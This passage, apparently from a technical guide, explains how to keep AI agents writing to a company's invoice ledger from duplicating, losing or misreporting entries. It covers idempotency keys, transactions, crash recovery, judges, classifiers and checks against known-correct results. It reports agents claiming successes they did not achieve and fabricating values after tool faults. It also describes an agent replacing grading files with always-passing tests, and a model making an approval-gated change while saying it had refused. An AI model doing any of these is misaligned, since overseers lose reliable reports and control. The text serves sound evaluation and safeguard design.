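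Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper computes its key from the agent, the action, the data and the current time period. The key stays the same across the wrapper's own retries. But if a new run repeats the call an hour later, the time period will probably have changed, and so will the key. In *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026), each tool's description instead lists the fields that make up the key, so the tool's developer chooses them rather than the model.

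Unlike an ordinary program, a language model may produce a different request when it runs again on the same invoice. Stripe compares the details of a repeated request with those of the original and returns an error if they differ. A ledger should do the same. If one run reads a scan as €1,190 and another reads it as €1,910, returning the first result without an error would hide the discrepancy from the company. If the harness saved the original request, it should resend that instead of asking the model to write a new one.

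### How current agents handle unknown outcomes

Li tested agents on these problems with a benchmark called LIMBO. It simulates six services, covering social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The tasks are ordinary office work, such as charging three customers, then notifying the finance team. LIMBO introduces twelve kinds of fault where a service receives a request. They include timeouts before and after the write, requests that take effect 90 seconds late, batches that stop halfway and requests that arrive twice.

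A hidden log of every completed write determines the score, so no model acts as a judge. A duplicate counts even if the agent later reverses it, because a refunded customer was still charged twice. The study covers 25,930 attempts by nine models from five companies, run in three commercial or open-source harnesses and one minimal harness.

These are the results for the six most capable models, before Li changed anything about the services:

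| Fault | Attempts with a duplicate | Could an immediate read-back settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Write took effect, reply lost** | 0.5% | Yes |
| **Write took effect, service returned a server error** | 8% | Yes |
| **Request still in flight** | 56% | No |
| **Request delivered twice** | 74% | No error prompts one |

The strong models nearly always checked whether a request had taken effect before resending it, which protects against duplicates when only the reply is lost. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18% of those lost-reply cases and in 47% of the cases with a misleading server error. The strong models also completed 99% of tasks when the request hadn't taken effect, so they didn't avoid duplicates by refusing to retry.

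 The 99% is for the strong and weak models together.

When the request was still in flight, agents that did the same careful checking often created duplicates. In 297 attempts, the agent checked or waited for less than a minute before resending, and 69% of these produced a duplicate. Another 123 agents waited at least a minute before resending, and all of them created a duplicate. Nearly all of these 123 were using services with lagging queries. For example, LIMBO's folder of sent emails can take two minutes to show a new message, so an email that goes out 90 seconds late may not appear for three and a half minutes. An agent that waits two minutes and looks would then find nothing. Of the 84 agents that did not resend the request, 1% ended up with a duplicate.

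A query that can't see recent writes may be worse than no query. In LIMBO, when a service offered no way to check, the strong models asked the simulated human operator for help in 87% of cases and created duplicates in 13%. When they could run such a query, they relied on the result and created duplicates in about 30%. The lower rate depends on having a good operator, though. LIMBO's operator always knows the truth and replies after 15 minutes, and by then a request delayed by 90 seconds has arrived.

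The figure for requests delivered twice was 74% or 75% for eight of the nine models. This suggests that it mainly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes had no protection against repetition. A different mix of services would give a different number. The 56% and 74% are rates among writes that had the fault, and Li didn't measure how often such faults happen in real systems. If the invoice company had one late write in every 1,000, a 56% duplicate rate would mean about one duplicate every two days.

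#### The effect of keys, waiting and automatic retries

Li then changed the services so that every write accepted an idempotency key, and ran four of the models again. The agents used keys in 98% of attempts without being told to, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for requests in flight, and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice.

The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Agents retried an in-flight request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries created a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those led to a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries created duplicates. The harness should therefore attach the key, starting with the first attempt, and replace any key the model supplies for a retry.

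Waiting worked well when the delay was short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds before checking made every write exactly once in 99% of attempts, slightly more often than with keys. With a 60-second wait, the rate was only 43%. When Li varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours, even an hour's wait reached only 84%, and the average attempt took 50 minutes. Keys that the harness attached automatically reached 94% in a minute and a half. The figures depend on the delays Li chose, but any fixed wait will miss requests that take longer.

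Some software libraries retry failed requests without telling the model. In LIMBO, these retries reduced the share of attempts with no missing or duplicate writes from 72% to 50%, because the library resent the request before the model could check anything. The company should turn off automatic retries for every write that has no key.

Safeguards can also increase duplicates. One of Li's programs told the model that the program would check before allowing any retry. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then asked the operator for help less often, and its duplicate rate for requests in flight rose from 50% to 71%. The program's check couldn't detect those requests any better than the model's own check could.

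In the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of attempts that produced a duplicate. Duplicates may be more common in real use, because every LIMBO task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, the duplicate rate for faults that a read-back could settle rose from 12% to 22%, mostly because of the weaker models. Li simulated all the services based on the documented behaviour of real ones.

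### Preventing partial writes

Even if each write happens exactly once, a run can still stop between two of them. The best protection is to put the supplier, the invoice lines and the total into one database transaction, so that a crash before the commit leaves nothing in the ledger. The reply to the commit can still get lost, but the company then only has to check whether the ledger contains the whole entry or none of it.

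A transaction shouldn't stay open while the model is running, because it can block other users of the ledger for minutes. The company can avoid this by giving the agent one tool that takes the complete invoice, instead of separate tools for adding a header and each line. The agent gathers all the details first, and the tool opens and commits the transaction in a fraction of a second.

An agent processing a forty-page invoice may need to save its work as it goes. It can write to a *staging table*, a separate table that the payment and reporting programs don't read. Once the staging table has all the lines, a short program checks that they add up to the invoice total and moves them into the ledger in a single transaction. A crash can therefore leave a partial invoice only in the staging table, where it can't cause a payment.

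*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that analyse data. Its agent works in cycles of exploring, executing and validating. Only validated results enter the shared workspace, and the agent discards failed attempts. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, it scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for Anthropic's Claude Code running the same model. With another model the gap was smaller, at 77.4% against 74.2%. When the researchers let failed steps stay in the workspace and the agent's memory, the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. This is some evidence that leftovers from failed work mislead the agent in later steps. But the researchers didn't interrupt any database writes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would protect a ledger.

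#### Emails, payments and other outside effects

Rolling back a database transaction doesn't unsend an email. If the program emails the supplier before it commits the entry and then crashes, the supplier has a confirmation for an invoice that isn't in the ledger. If it commits the entry first and crashes before sending the email, the invoice is in the ledger but the supplier gets no confirmation.

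An *outbox* solves this problem. It is a table in the same database that lists messages waiting to go out. The program adds the ledger entry and the message in one transaction, so either both are saved or neither is, and a separate program sends the messages afterwards. If that second program crashes after sending a message but before marking it as sent, it may send the message again. Payment instructions in an outbox therefore need idempotency keys as well.

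*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to any tool an agent uses. A developer labels each tool's effects as reversible, delayable or irreversible. Calls to reversible tools, such as hotel bookings, go through at once. Atomix holds back delayable effects and irreversible ones, such as emails, until the whole group of actions is ready to commit. If something fails, it drops whatever it held back and cancels the reversible actions, starting with the most recent where one depends on another.

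In one test, GPT-4.1 carried out 30 simulated retail customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. It completed 57% of the tasks without leaving residue when it used Atomix, compared with 0% to 7% for most alternatives. A simpler method, restarting the agent from a saved checkpoint, reached 53%, only one task fewer, so Atomix has no clear advantage over checkpoints for recovery alone.

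The advantage appears with irreversible actions. The researchers tested 500 cases in which an email should not be sent because the work behind it had failed or become invalid. Atomix sent none of them. Restarting from checkpoints sent 200, and cancelling actions afterwards sent 400, since an email can't be cancelled once it has arrived. Two other methods that held emails back until the end also sent none, so the benefit comes from holding emails back, which is not unique to Atomix. When the researchers deliberately gave the email tool the wrong label, 300 went out. These labels therefore need as careful a review as access rights.

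Holding back a group of actions doesn't guarantee that either all of them take effect or none do. If the group contains two emails and the second keeps failing after the first has gone out, no software outside the email service can undo the first. In that case, Mohammadi and colleagues have Atomix stop and record which action succeeded. Their prototype runs as a single process, and they don't claim that it fully survives its own crashes.

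#### Undoing a write that others can already see

Once a transaction has committed, the database can no longer roll it back. To undo it, the company needs a *compensating action*, a new write that cancels the effect of the old one. In accounting this is normally a reversing entry, which leaves the original visible. The compensating action doesn't erase what happened in between, such as a report someone ran while the wrong entry was there. It can time out like any other write, so it needs its own key.

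The order matters when other records depend on the entry. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a system that refuses a compensating action if it would leave dependent records without their basis. One example is refunding a reservation after goods that depend on it have shipped. Likewise, the invoice company should deal with any payment that refers to an entry before reversing that entry.

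### Resolving the 40 crashed runs

For the 40 crashed runs, the company can adopt a rule from *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for the software that runs agents. The software records each write before sending it. If a crash leaves a write without a confirmed result, its status stays "unknown" until there is evidence. The software may ask the outside service for a receipt if the service offers one, but it may not assume that a missing reply means nothing happened or blindly resend the request.

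Suppose the company's ledger accepts keys and the harness saved each request before sending it. For each crashed run, a recovery program then does the following:

1. It makes sure that the old run can't start any new writes, using the lease and fencing token.
2. It looks up the requests that the run sent.
3. It queries the main ledger for every row linked to the scan, and compares the rows with the saved requests.
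4. It chooses an action from the table below.

| What the ledger contains | Runs | Action |
|---|---|---|
| **No entry** | 25 | Retry with the same key |
| **One complete entry that matches the saved request** | 10 | Record it as done and write nothing |
| **Part of an entry** | 5 | Send it to a person |

If the program finds two entries, or can't get a clear answer from the ledger, that case goes to a person too.

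Any of the 25 entries missing from the query's results could still be on its way to the ledger, so the retry must use the original key. If the run had already sent its request, the program resends the saved copy. If the run crashed while reading the scan, a new run starts from the beginning and uses the key for that scan. If the ledger didn't accept keys, the program would have to wait as long as a request could take to arrive before retrying. If that time had no known limit, a person would have to handle every run with an unconfirmed write.

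For the 10 complete entries, the read-back confirms that the ledger contains what the agent tried to write, but it doesn't show whether the agent read the invoices correctly. All 10 are right, but the company doesn't know that yet, so these entries need the same checks as the 960 from runs that ended normally.

The 5 partial entries are harder to repair automatically. The run may have crashed before it read the remaining lines, leaving no saved request for them, and a new run might read the invoice differently. The payment program may also have picked up the incomplete amount. A person can compare the scan, the saved requests and the current rows, then complete the entry or reverse it. If the company had used one transaction per invoice, these crashes would have left nothing in the ledger, and the program could have retried those runs along with the other 25.

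## What the agent's report and transcript can show

After the company has dealt with the crashed runs, it still doesn't know which 30 of the 960 records from normal runs are wrong. But it already has the agent's closing message and the transcript of its tool calls for each of these runs. If these were enough to tell the 30 wrong records from the 930 correct ones, nobody would have to open the ledger.

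### How often agents claim a success they didn't achieve

When the agent reports an honest failure, such as "I couldn't read the total, so I haven't entered this invoice", a clerk can take over. A false success doesn't alert the clerk to a problem. Suppose the agent ends all 960 normal runs with some version of "invoice entered". The 30 wrong records are then false successes, and the clerk can't tell them from the 930 correct ones by reading the message.

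An agent can report a false success without lying. For example, an agent that mistook the pre-tax amount for the total will report that it entered the total. A false success has the same effect on the company whether or not the agent lied.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) has the largest count of false successes, using runs from two existing tests. In one of them, tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and a program compares the final state of the database with the state the task required. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight model families from the test's public leaderboard, and 1,730 of them had failed.

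Advani sorted the failed runs by searching each closing message for phrases that indicate completion, such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and phrases that indicate failure or a handover of the customer, such as "I cannot". Advani counted the 616 runs with only completion phrases as false successes, the 753 with only failure or handover phrases as honest failures, and the 361 with both or neither as ambiguous. A human check of 200 labels confirmed about 92% of them.

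False successes made up 45% to 48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check whether the agent's fix worked, which may reduce or expose false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom was the only domain where the customer could check, and it had just 15 false successes. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in the failed runs it tended to generate arguments that its action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

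These are shares of failures. False successes make up about 6% of all 9,876 runs, which is the more relevant number for a company estimating how many wrong records to expect.

The second test, AppWorld, has agents carry out personal tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field when it finishes, so Advani didn't have to interpret any wording. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry (75.8%), the agent wrote "success". This number needs more caution than the others, partly because the models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani also left out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the result. That exclusion was reasonable, since a field that never varies isn't a self-assessment, but a company could easily buy an agent with that design.

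A much smaller test by a single developer, which nobody else has repeated, found even less honesty. Two models each attempted four simple web browser tasks 20 times, for 160 runs in total. A program checked the final page against a condition that the developer had set in advance and hidden from the agent. In 91 runs, the agents claimed a success they hadn't achieved, and they never reported a failure. All 91 came from three of the tasks, because both models always completed the fourth, logging in to a website. But when the developer killed the session halfway through the login, one of the models reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. Agents may be honest about the failures they notice but not notice most of them.

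### Asking another model to judge the transcript

A common way to monitor agents is to give the transcript to a second language model, the *judge*, and ask it whether the agent completed the task. Judges cost less than human reviewers and don't need access to the ledger.

Advani tested five judges on about 200 tau2-bench runs, roughly half false successes and half real ones. Each judge answered yes or no and gave its confidence, which Advani turned into a suspicion score. Advani measured the judges' quality by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

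No judge scored above 0.65, although Advani tried five ways of asking, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it didn't see the agent's closing message. Two models built for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, scored at most 0.57. Sonnet scored only 0.63 even when it received the official task description, including the list of actions the agent should have taken. It could have compared that list with the tool calls in the transcript, but evidently didn't do so reliably.

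Advani's explanation is that judges take confident wording as evidence. Three of the five judges rated runs that ended in words such as "successfully" as more complete than runs that ended in an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened. Four also did slightly better without the closing message. If this is right, judges are weakest on false successes, the runs where the company most needs them, because a false success by definition ends with a claim of success.

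The AppWorld results, with a best score of 0.54, are a weaker second confirmation than they seem. Advani compared false successes with honest failures and asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, which it hadn't in either group. A judge that correctly called every run a failure, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, also got poor results from a judge, on 660 runs of an older version of the customer-service test. The judge, a mid-sized Mistral model, called 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence scores separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.43). Most of the failed runs ended with the agent stopping or handing the customer to a person, but some successful runs correctly ended with the same polite handover, and only the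 database showed which runs had succeeded.

Judges have done better elsewhere. *MCAIR* (2026) compares several ways of detecting final reports that don't match what the agent did. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a small and fairly old model, and it scored between 0.72 and 0.83. Giving it the full transcript instead of only the last part didn't help and sometimes made its results worse, perhaps because old errors and abandoned drafts distracted it. So a company shouldn't assume that a longer transcript will make a judge more accurate.

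Nearly all of these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones may score higher. None of Advani's judges could look anything up in the database.

### A trained classifier does better

Advani also trained simple programs, called *classifiers*, to recognise false successes. One type counts the words and word pairs in a transcript, weights them by how unusual they are, and learns from labelled examples which ones go with false success. The classifiers work without interpreting the task, and each takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

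On tau2-bench they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that hadn't appeared in their training data. This table compares the classifier with the best judge when each flags a fixed share of runs for a person to check:

| Share of runs flagged | False successes found by classifier | False successes found by judge | Classifier's flags that were right | Judge's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
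| **5%** | 51% | 6% | 72% | 56% |
| **10%** | 72% | 13% | 50% | 58% |
| **20%** | 89% | 25% | 31% | 55% |

At a 10% flag rate, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags at that rate were false alarms.

The two results aren't directly comparable, however, because the figures imply that about 45% of the runs in the judge's test were false successes, against about 7% in the classifier's. At the 45% rate, even a perfect judge that may flag only 10% of runs can find no more than 22% of the false successes. The judge's 13% is therefore less poor than it looks next to the classifier's 72%.

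The classifier still comes out far ahead if both work on the same runs. At the 10% setting, the classifier flagged about 5% of the real successes by mistake and the judge about 8%. Applied to the 960 invoices, those rates give the following:

- The classifier flags about 72 records, of which 22 are wrong.
- The judge flags about 75 records, of which 4 are wrong.
- A clerk who picks 75 records at random finds 2 wrong ones.

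This calculation assumes that wrong invoices leave as many clues in the transcript as failed customer-service requests do, but they probably leave fewer. A run that skipped a refund looks different from one that made it, whereas a run that entered €1,000 instead of the correct total of €1,190 may differ from a correct run only in that number.

The classifier could also score well partly by spotting phrases that claim completion. Every run labeled a false success contains one, because Advani used these phrases to find false successes, while real successes don't need one. Advani tested for this by removing the 30 most informative words and word pairs, which barely reduced the classifier's performance, and by hiding the whole closing message, which lowered the AUROC only from 0.932 to 0.924. These higher numbers come from easier tests than the 0.83, but they suggest that the rest of the transcript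 carries most of the same information.

The AppWorld classifier scored 0.95 at separating false successes from failures the agent reported, in a test that included only failed runs. The company can already tell those apart, because the status field shows where the agent claimed success. The company needs to separate false successes from real ones, which the 0.95 doesn't measure.

Classifiers also transfer badly to new kinds of work. When Advani trained one on airline requests and tested it on retail requests, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to around 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier's AUROC back to between 0.79 and 0.83. At 30 wrong records a day, the invoice company would have 100 false successes in under a week, but somebody would have to find them all before the company could use them for training. A classifier trained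 on 2024 models scored 0.73 on newer ones, so the company would have to retrain its classifier when it changed the agent's model.

### Narrower questions, and access to the data

One evaluation had much more success with a judge. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. Three agents carried out 12 office tasks, such as onboarding an employee or handling a refund, ten times at each institute. The researchers mainly tested whether agents leak confidential data, but they also found agents that claimed to have sent, uploaded or booked something without making the tool call.

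In one flight-booking run, the agent clicked the "Pay" button and didn't look at the page that followed. It then said it could see a message confirming the payment, but the page still showed the payment form. The agent next claimed to see the reservation details, and added two flights to the user's calendar with times and a reservation number it had never seen confirmed.

Baek and colleagues report that the judge generally caught such claims. When an agent told a new employee that the handbook was attached to an email, the judge found no attachment in the tool call that sent the email and marked the requirement as unmet. People reviewed a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the requirements in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's.

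Those high rates don't show what share of false claims the judge caught. Agents met more than four-fifths of the requirements, so a judge that approved everything would also have agreed with the reviewers most of the time. The reviewers checked runs using the same kind of record as the judge, so if a tool falsely reported success, both could have missed it.

This judge probably did so much better than Advani's because of the questions it was given. Advani's judges had to give one verdict on a whole conversation. The institutes wrote between 5 and 15 factual yes-or-no questions for each task, asking, for example, whether an email contained an API key rather than whether it contained anything sensitive. The judge could answer most of them by finding one tool call and reading its inputs. But this explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different tasks and different judges,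 and nobody has run both methods on the same transcripts. The invoice company could try factual questions with little effort, such as "Did the agent call the tool that creates an entry?" and "Does the amount in that call match the gross total on the scan?" To answer the second question, the judge has to see the scan as well as the transcript, which makes it a second reader of the invoice.

A transcript may not contain the answer even to a good question. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists mistakes by judges that assess phone agents, mostly from screenshots. Some judges rejected completed tasks because nothing on the screen showed that the agent had deleted an item from a database. Others accepted tasks because the screen looked right, or missed that the agent had done only part of the task or picked the wrong date.

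The obvious remedy is to let the judge look for itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, draws the line between judges that work from whatever text they receive and judges that go and collect evidence. Researchers have built several of the second kind this year:

- *AJ-Bench* (2026) is a test for such judges. It gives each one a summary of the agent's run and tools for inspecting the environment, and asks it to confirm that the expected changes exist and are correct.
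- *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge for agents that operate a computer. It can search the agent's action log, look at the current screen, read files and query databases, and it records where each piece of evidence came from.
- *Veritas* (2026) has a model write a checking program for each task. On tau2-bench, the program receives the messages and the contents of the database before and after the run.

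*OpenComputer* (2026) suggests how much access to an application's state improves scoring. It scored 120 runs by computer-operating agents with two methods that used the same checklist. A judge that read the agent's reasoning and actions agreed with human verdicts on 95 runs, while a fixed program that read the application's state agreed on 113. The difference was smaller on single checklist items, 92.2% against 97.3%, but one wrong item is often enough to make the verdict on a whole task wrong. The team that designed the test also built the program, which may have helped the program's results, and the checks had to be written for each application.

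This result suggests that a good part of the judges' difficulty comes from missing information. A company that has the choice should therefore give the judge read-only access to the ledger before trying a better prompt. The result doesn't settle whether a language model with query tools would do as well as the fixed program.

### How a tool fault becomes a plausible wrong answer

In the cases so far, a careful reader of the transcript could often have found the missing tool call. Other errors leave a transcript in which every step looks right. Suppose the tool that reads scans returns the first two pages of a three-page invoice and reports success. The agent adds up the lines it received and enters the sum. The arithmetic is correct and the agent's closing message matches its tool calls, but the amount is too low.

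Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied such cases by breaking tools on purpose. Their agents worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases, a local web server and a command line. For each run, the researchers planned one of nine faults, such as a timeout, a locked database, a denied permission or a result missing some of its data. They ran 2,100 of these tests across four models. A judge with access to the correct answers classified each final answer as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication, meaning that the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

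Overall, 45.6% of the answers were correct, 37.1% were honest failures and 17.3% were fabrications. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least often, in 5.5% of its runs, and the small Llama-3.1-8B most often, in 25.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from faults almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated in 19% of runs, so a model with a high success rate can still fabricate often when it fails. Because the researchers planned a fault for every run, these figures don't measure how often agents fabricate in ordinary work.

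The type of fault mattered more than the model:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Part of the data missing** | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| **Garbled data** | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| **Timeout** | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| **Permission refused** | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| **Database locked** | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

When a tool refused access, agents could rarely finish the task, but they usually said so. When a tool returned incomplete data, they often carried on. In one run, the agent reported total revenue of 32,000.00 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the rows. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since the agent invented nothing and correctly added the numbers it had.

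A follow-up experiment supports the idea that the returned data causes the problem. Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the timing of the fault the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, in 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

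Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers in only 7% of runs. When the data was incomplete or garbled, agents nearly always accepted the first result, which the researchers call *silent ingestion*. This also explains the result of the browser test, where the agent reported a killed session but not subtler failures.

#### What a monitor can catch

The researchers then added a monitor that combined a stronger model with ordinary code. After a tool returned an error, the model reviewed each later step and could send the agent a correction. Before the agent gave its final answer, the code made two main checks. It looked for the answer's values in the tools' outputs, and if the answer was a sum, average or count, it recalculated it from the rows the agent had retrieved. The model then checked only whether the agent had answered the wrong question. If a check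 failed, the agent got one chance to revise.

With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the model's final check, the code achieved most of the gain in correct answers, but fabrications fell only to 13.4%. An earlier version that only asked the model whether an answer was fabricated rejected 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones, not much better than rejecting answers at random.

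The monitor helped least with incomplete data, where agents fabricated most. Fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and with the code checks alone they didn't fall at all. In 224 of 324 such runs the monitor never acted, because it was triggered by error messages and there were none. The recalculation didn't help either, because the agent's total was correct for the rows it received. Finding these errors requires knowing how many rows or pages there should have been. For instance, a fixed check could compare the number of pages returned with the number in the scan file.

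Two cheaper measures had opposite effects on fabrications. Instructing the agent never to state a value that no tool had returned lowered fabrications to 13.7%. Most of that reduction came after visible errors, and the instruction did not help when data was incomplete. Stopping the agent from reasoning in writing before each action raised fabrications to 25.6% and left the share of correct answers unchanged. A company that turns off this reasoning to save money may therefore get the same completion rate but more wrong records.

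### Making the agent look before it says "done"

The harness can refuse to accept the agent's report until the agent has checked its own result. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested this with agents that design mechanical parts. The agent reads a written specification, such as a flange with six holes in a circle, and writes code that builds a 3D model. Software can measure the finished model exactly, so checking it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A *silent failure* is a run in which the code produces a valid part and the agent says it is done, but at least one measurement is wrong.

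Four models attempted 13 tasks three times each, for a total of 156 attempts per setup. In the first setup, the agent wrote its code once, without feedback. It claimed to be done in 98% of attempts, and 22 of the 156 were silent failures. In the second setup, the harness built the part and sent back its measurements, and the agent could revise its code. The harness accepted "done" only after the agent had received measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell to 5, and the share of attempts that produced a correct part rose from 64% to 78%.

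The drop from 22 to 5 silent failures combines the effects of two changes, the measurements and the rule about when the agent may claim success. To separate them, Rodrigues and colleagues reran the second setup with the same measurements but without the rule, and got 14 silent failures. So the measurements alone may account for the fall from 22 to 14, and the rule for the fall from 14 to 5. The second fall is less certain than it looks, because the difference is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056) and the rule didn't help one of the four models. There is stronger evidence that the rule makes agents' claims of success more accurate in general. With the rule, 96% of the parts that agents called done were correct, compared with 68% without it.

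The total also depends on one task, an L-shaped bracket whose description could be read two ways. With that task excluded, silent failures still fell from 16 to 2 of 144, so the ambiguity doesn't explain the improvement.

The harness never gave the agent the expected measurements, so the agent itself had to compare the actual ones with the specification. This check sometimes failed even when the agent had noticed the problem. One agent wrote that the hole through its part was only half as long as required and still ended with "done".

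The researchers also tried using the same model as a separate checker, which saw the measurements and decided whether to accept the part. This left 4 silent failures, about as few as the rule did, but the checker held back 11 correct parts, and the agents produced no more correct parts than they did without feedback. The simple rule was better for this kind of work, although it used about 13 times as much input text as a single attempt.

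The invoice company could apply the same rule by having the harness reject "invoice entered" until the agent has read the entry back from the ledger after its last write. This would catch a missing entry, a lost line or a decimal point that moved during the write. It would be much less effective at catching pre-tax amounts entered as totals. In the design test, the agent could read the plain-text specification correctly every time, but an agent that mistakes the pre-tax amount on a scan for the total will find the amount it expects in the ledger. The harness could ask it to reread the scan before comparing, but the same model may well repeat the mistake.

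### Choosing which records to check first

No method here is accurate enough to approve or reject a record without a person checking it. Advani describes even the better-performing classifier as a way to choose cases for review, and Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their own detector to rank runs. A signal is useful for deciding what to review if it does better than picking records at random.

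Some useful signals are simple. In the runs that Naagarajan and Streif examined, the number of steps alone had an AUROC of 0.72, because failed runs tended to be longer. But transcript length had an AUROC of 0.74 on airline tasks and only 0.46 on retail tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter. The company would have to compare each run with others of the same kind, such as runs on invoices of similar length from the same supplier.

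Their own detector uses the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes the transcript. It learns the activations typical of successful runs and measures how much each new run's activations differ from them. It scored 0.79, but only 0.62 on failures where no tool had returned an error. The detector needs no examples of failure, which helps a company that hasn't found many yet. But the company has to run the model on its own machines to read the activations, which isn't possible with most commercial models.

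A signal taken from text can also stop working for reasons unrelated to the agent. A detector based on the transcript's wording fell from 0.81 to 0.55, close to guessing, when a different model played the customer. The same could happen to the invoice company if a large supplier redesigned its invoices or the scanning software changed its output format.

If a clerk has time to open 72 records a day, the company could start with runs that contain a tool error or an unusual number of steps, then follow the classifier's ranking. The clerk should also open some records that no signal flagged, because the flagged ones alone can't show how many errors the ranking misses. The ranking is likely to miss the pre-tax amounts, since a run that misread the total can have the usual number of steps, no tool errors and an ordinary closing message. Someone has to compare the amount in the ledger with the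 right one to find the mistake.

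## Comparing records with known-correct results

A *known-correct result* is the right record for a case, established independently of the agent. If the company has one for an invoice, a program can compare it with the ledger, and nobody has to interpret what the agent wrote. Known-correct results are expensive to establish, so most companies will have them for only a small share of their records.

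### The comparison step by step

For each invoice with a known answer, the company does the following:

1. Before the run, someone writes down what the ledger should contain afterwards, including which other records may change.
2. The company stores this answer where the agent can't reach it.
3. After the run, a program reads the ledger afresh through its own read-only account.
4. The program compares the new entry with the answer field by field, using a rule chosen for each field.
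5. The program lists everything else the run changed, and fails the run if the answer doesn't allow one of those changes.

The clerk should determine the correct answer before seeing the agent's entry, because a clerk who sees the entry first may accept it too easily. For example, if the agent mistakenly entered the pre-tax amount of €1,000, the clerk will find that number on the scan and may assume the entry is right.

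A password may not be enough to protect the known-correct results from the agent. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-Lancer, a coding test that kept its grading files in a password-protected archive. An agent could replace the files with a test that always passes, even without the password, and score 100% without doing any of the work. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, described in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. The invoice company could make a similar mistake by testing the agent on an old invoice while the original entry is still in its copy of the ledger.

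The program needs its own account because a query through the agent's database connection can return changes that the agent has made but not yet committed. Those changes disappear if the transaction fails. The agent's description of the result shouldn't count as evidence either. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested nine models on business-software tasks, including a change that needed a board's approval. One model family made the change while saying it had refused.

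For the last step, the program needs a *diff*, a list of differences between the database before and after the run. *Agent-Diff* (2026) builds it from the rows that the run inserted, deleted and updated, and recognises an updated row by its primary key, the identifier that stays the same when other fields change. Let D be the changes in the diff, R the changes that the task requires, and P those that it merely permits, such as a new "last modified" time. The run passes if

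R ⊆ D ⊆ R ∪ P

A result is correct if every required change happened and any other changes were permitted. The program must count each inserted row as a separate change, or it will treat two identical entries as one.

The diff should cover user permissions and settings as well as ordinary data. The harness in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares all of these before and after each trial. An agent could give itself permission to delete entries without changing any invoices, and a diff of the invoices alone would miss this.

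The agent is usually the only one writing to the database in a test, but clerks and other programs may be changing a live ledger at the same time. Comparing the ledger before and after a run would therefore mix their changes with the agent's. The company can isolate the agent's changes by filtering the database's change log by the agent's credential and run identifier. Changes that the ledger makes automatically after a new entry, such as an updated supplier balance, belong on the required or permitted list.

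### How tau2-bench and AppWorld grade runs

In the customer-service test tau2-bench, the right answer for an airline or retail task is the whole database as it should look after the conversation. The airline database contains 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations (Barres, Dong and colleagues, *τ²-Bench*, 2025). The agent must also have told the customer the essential information, which a database can't show (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026).

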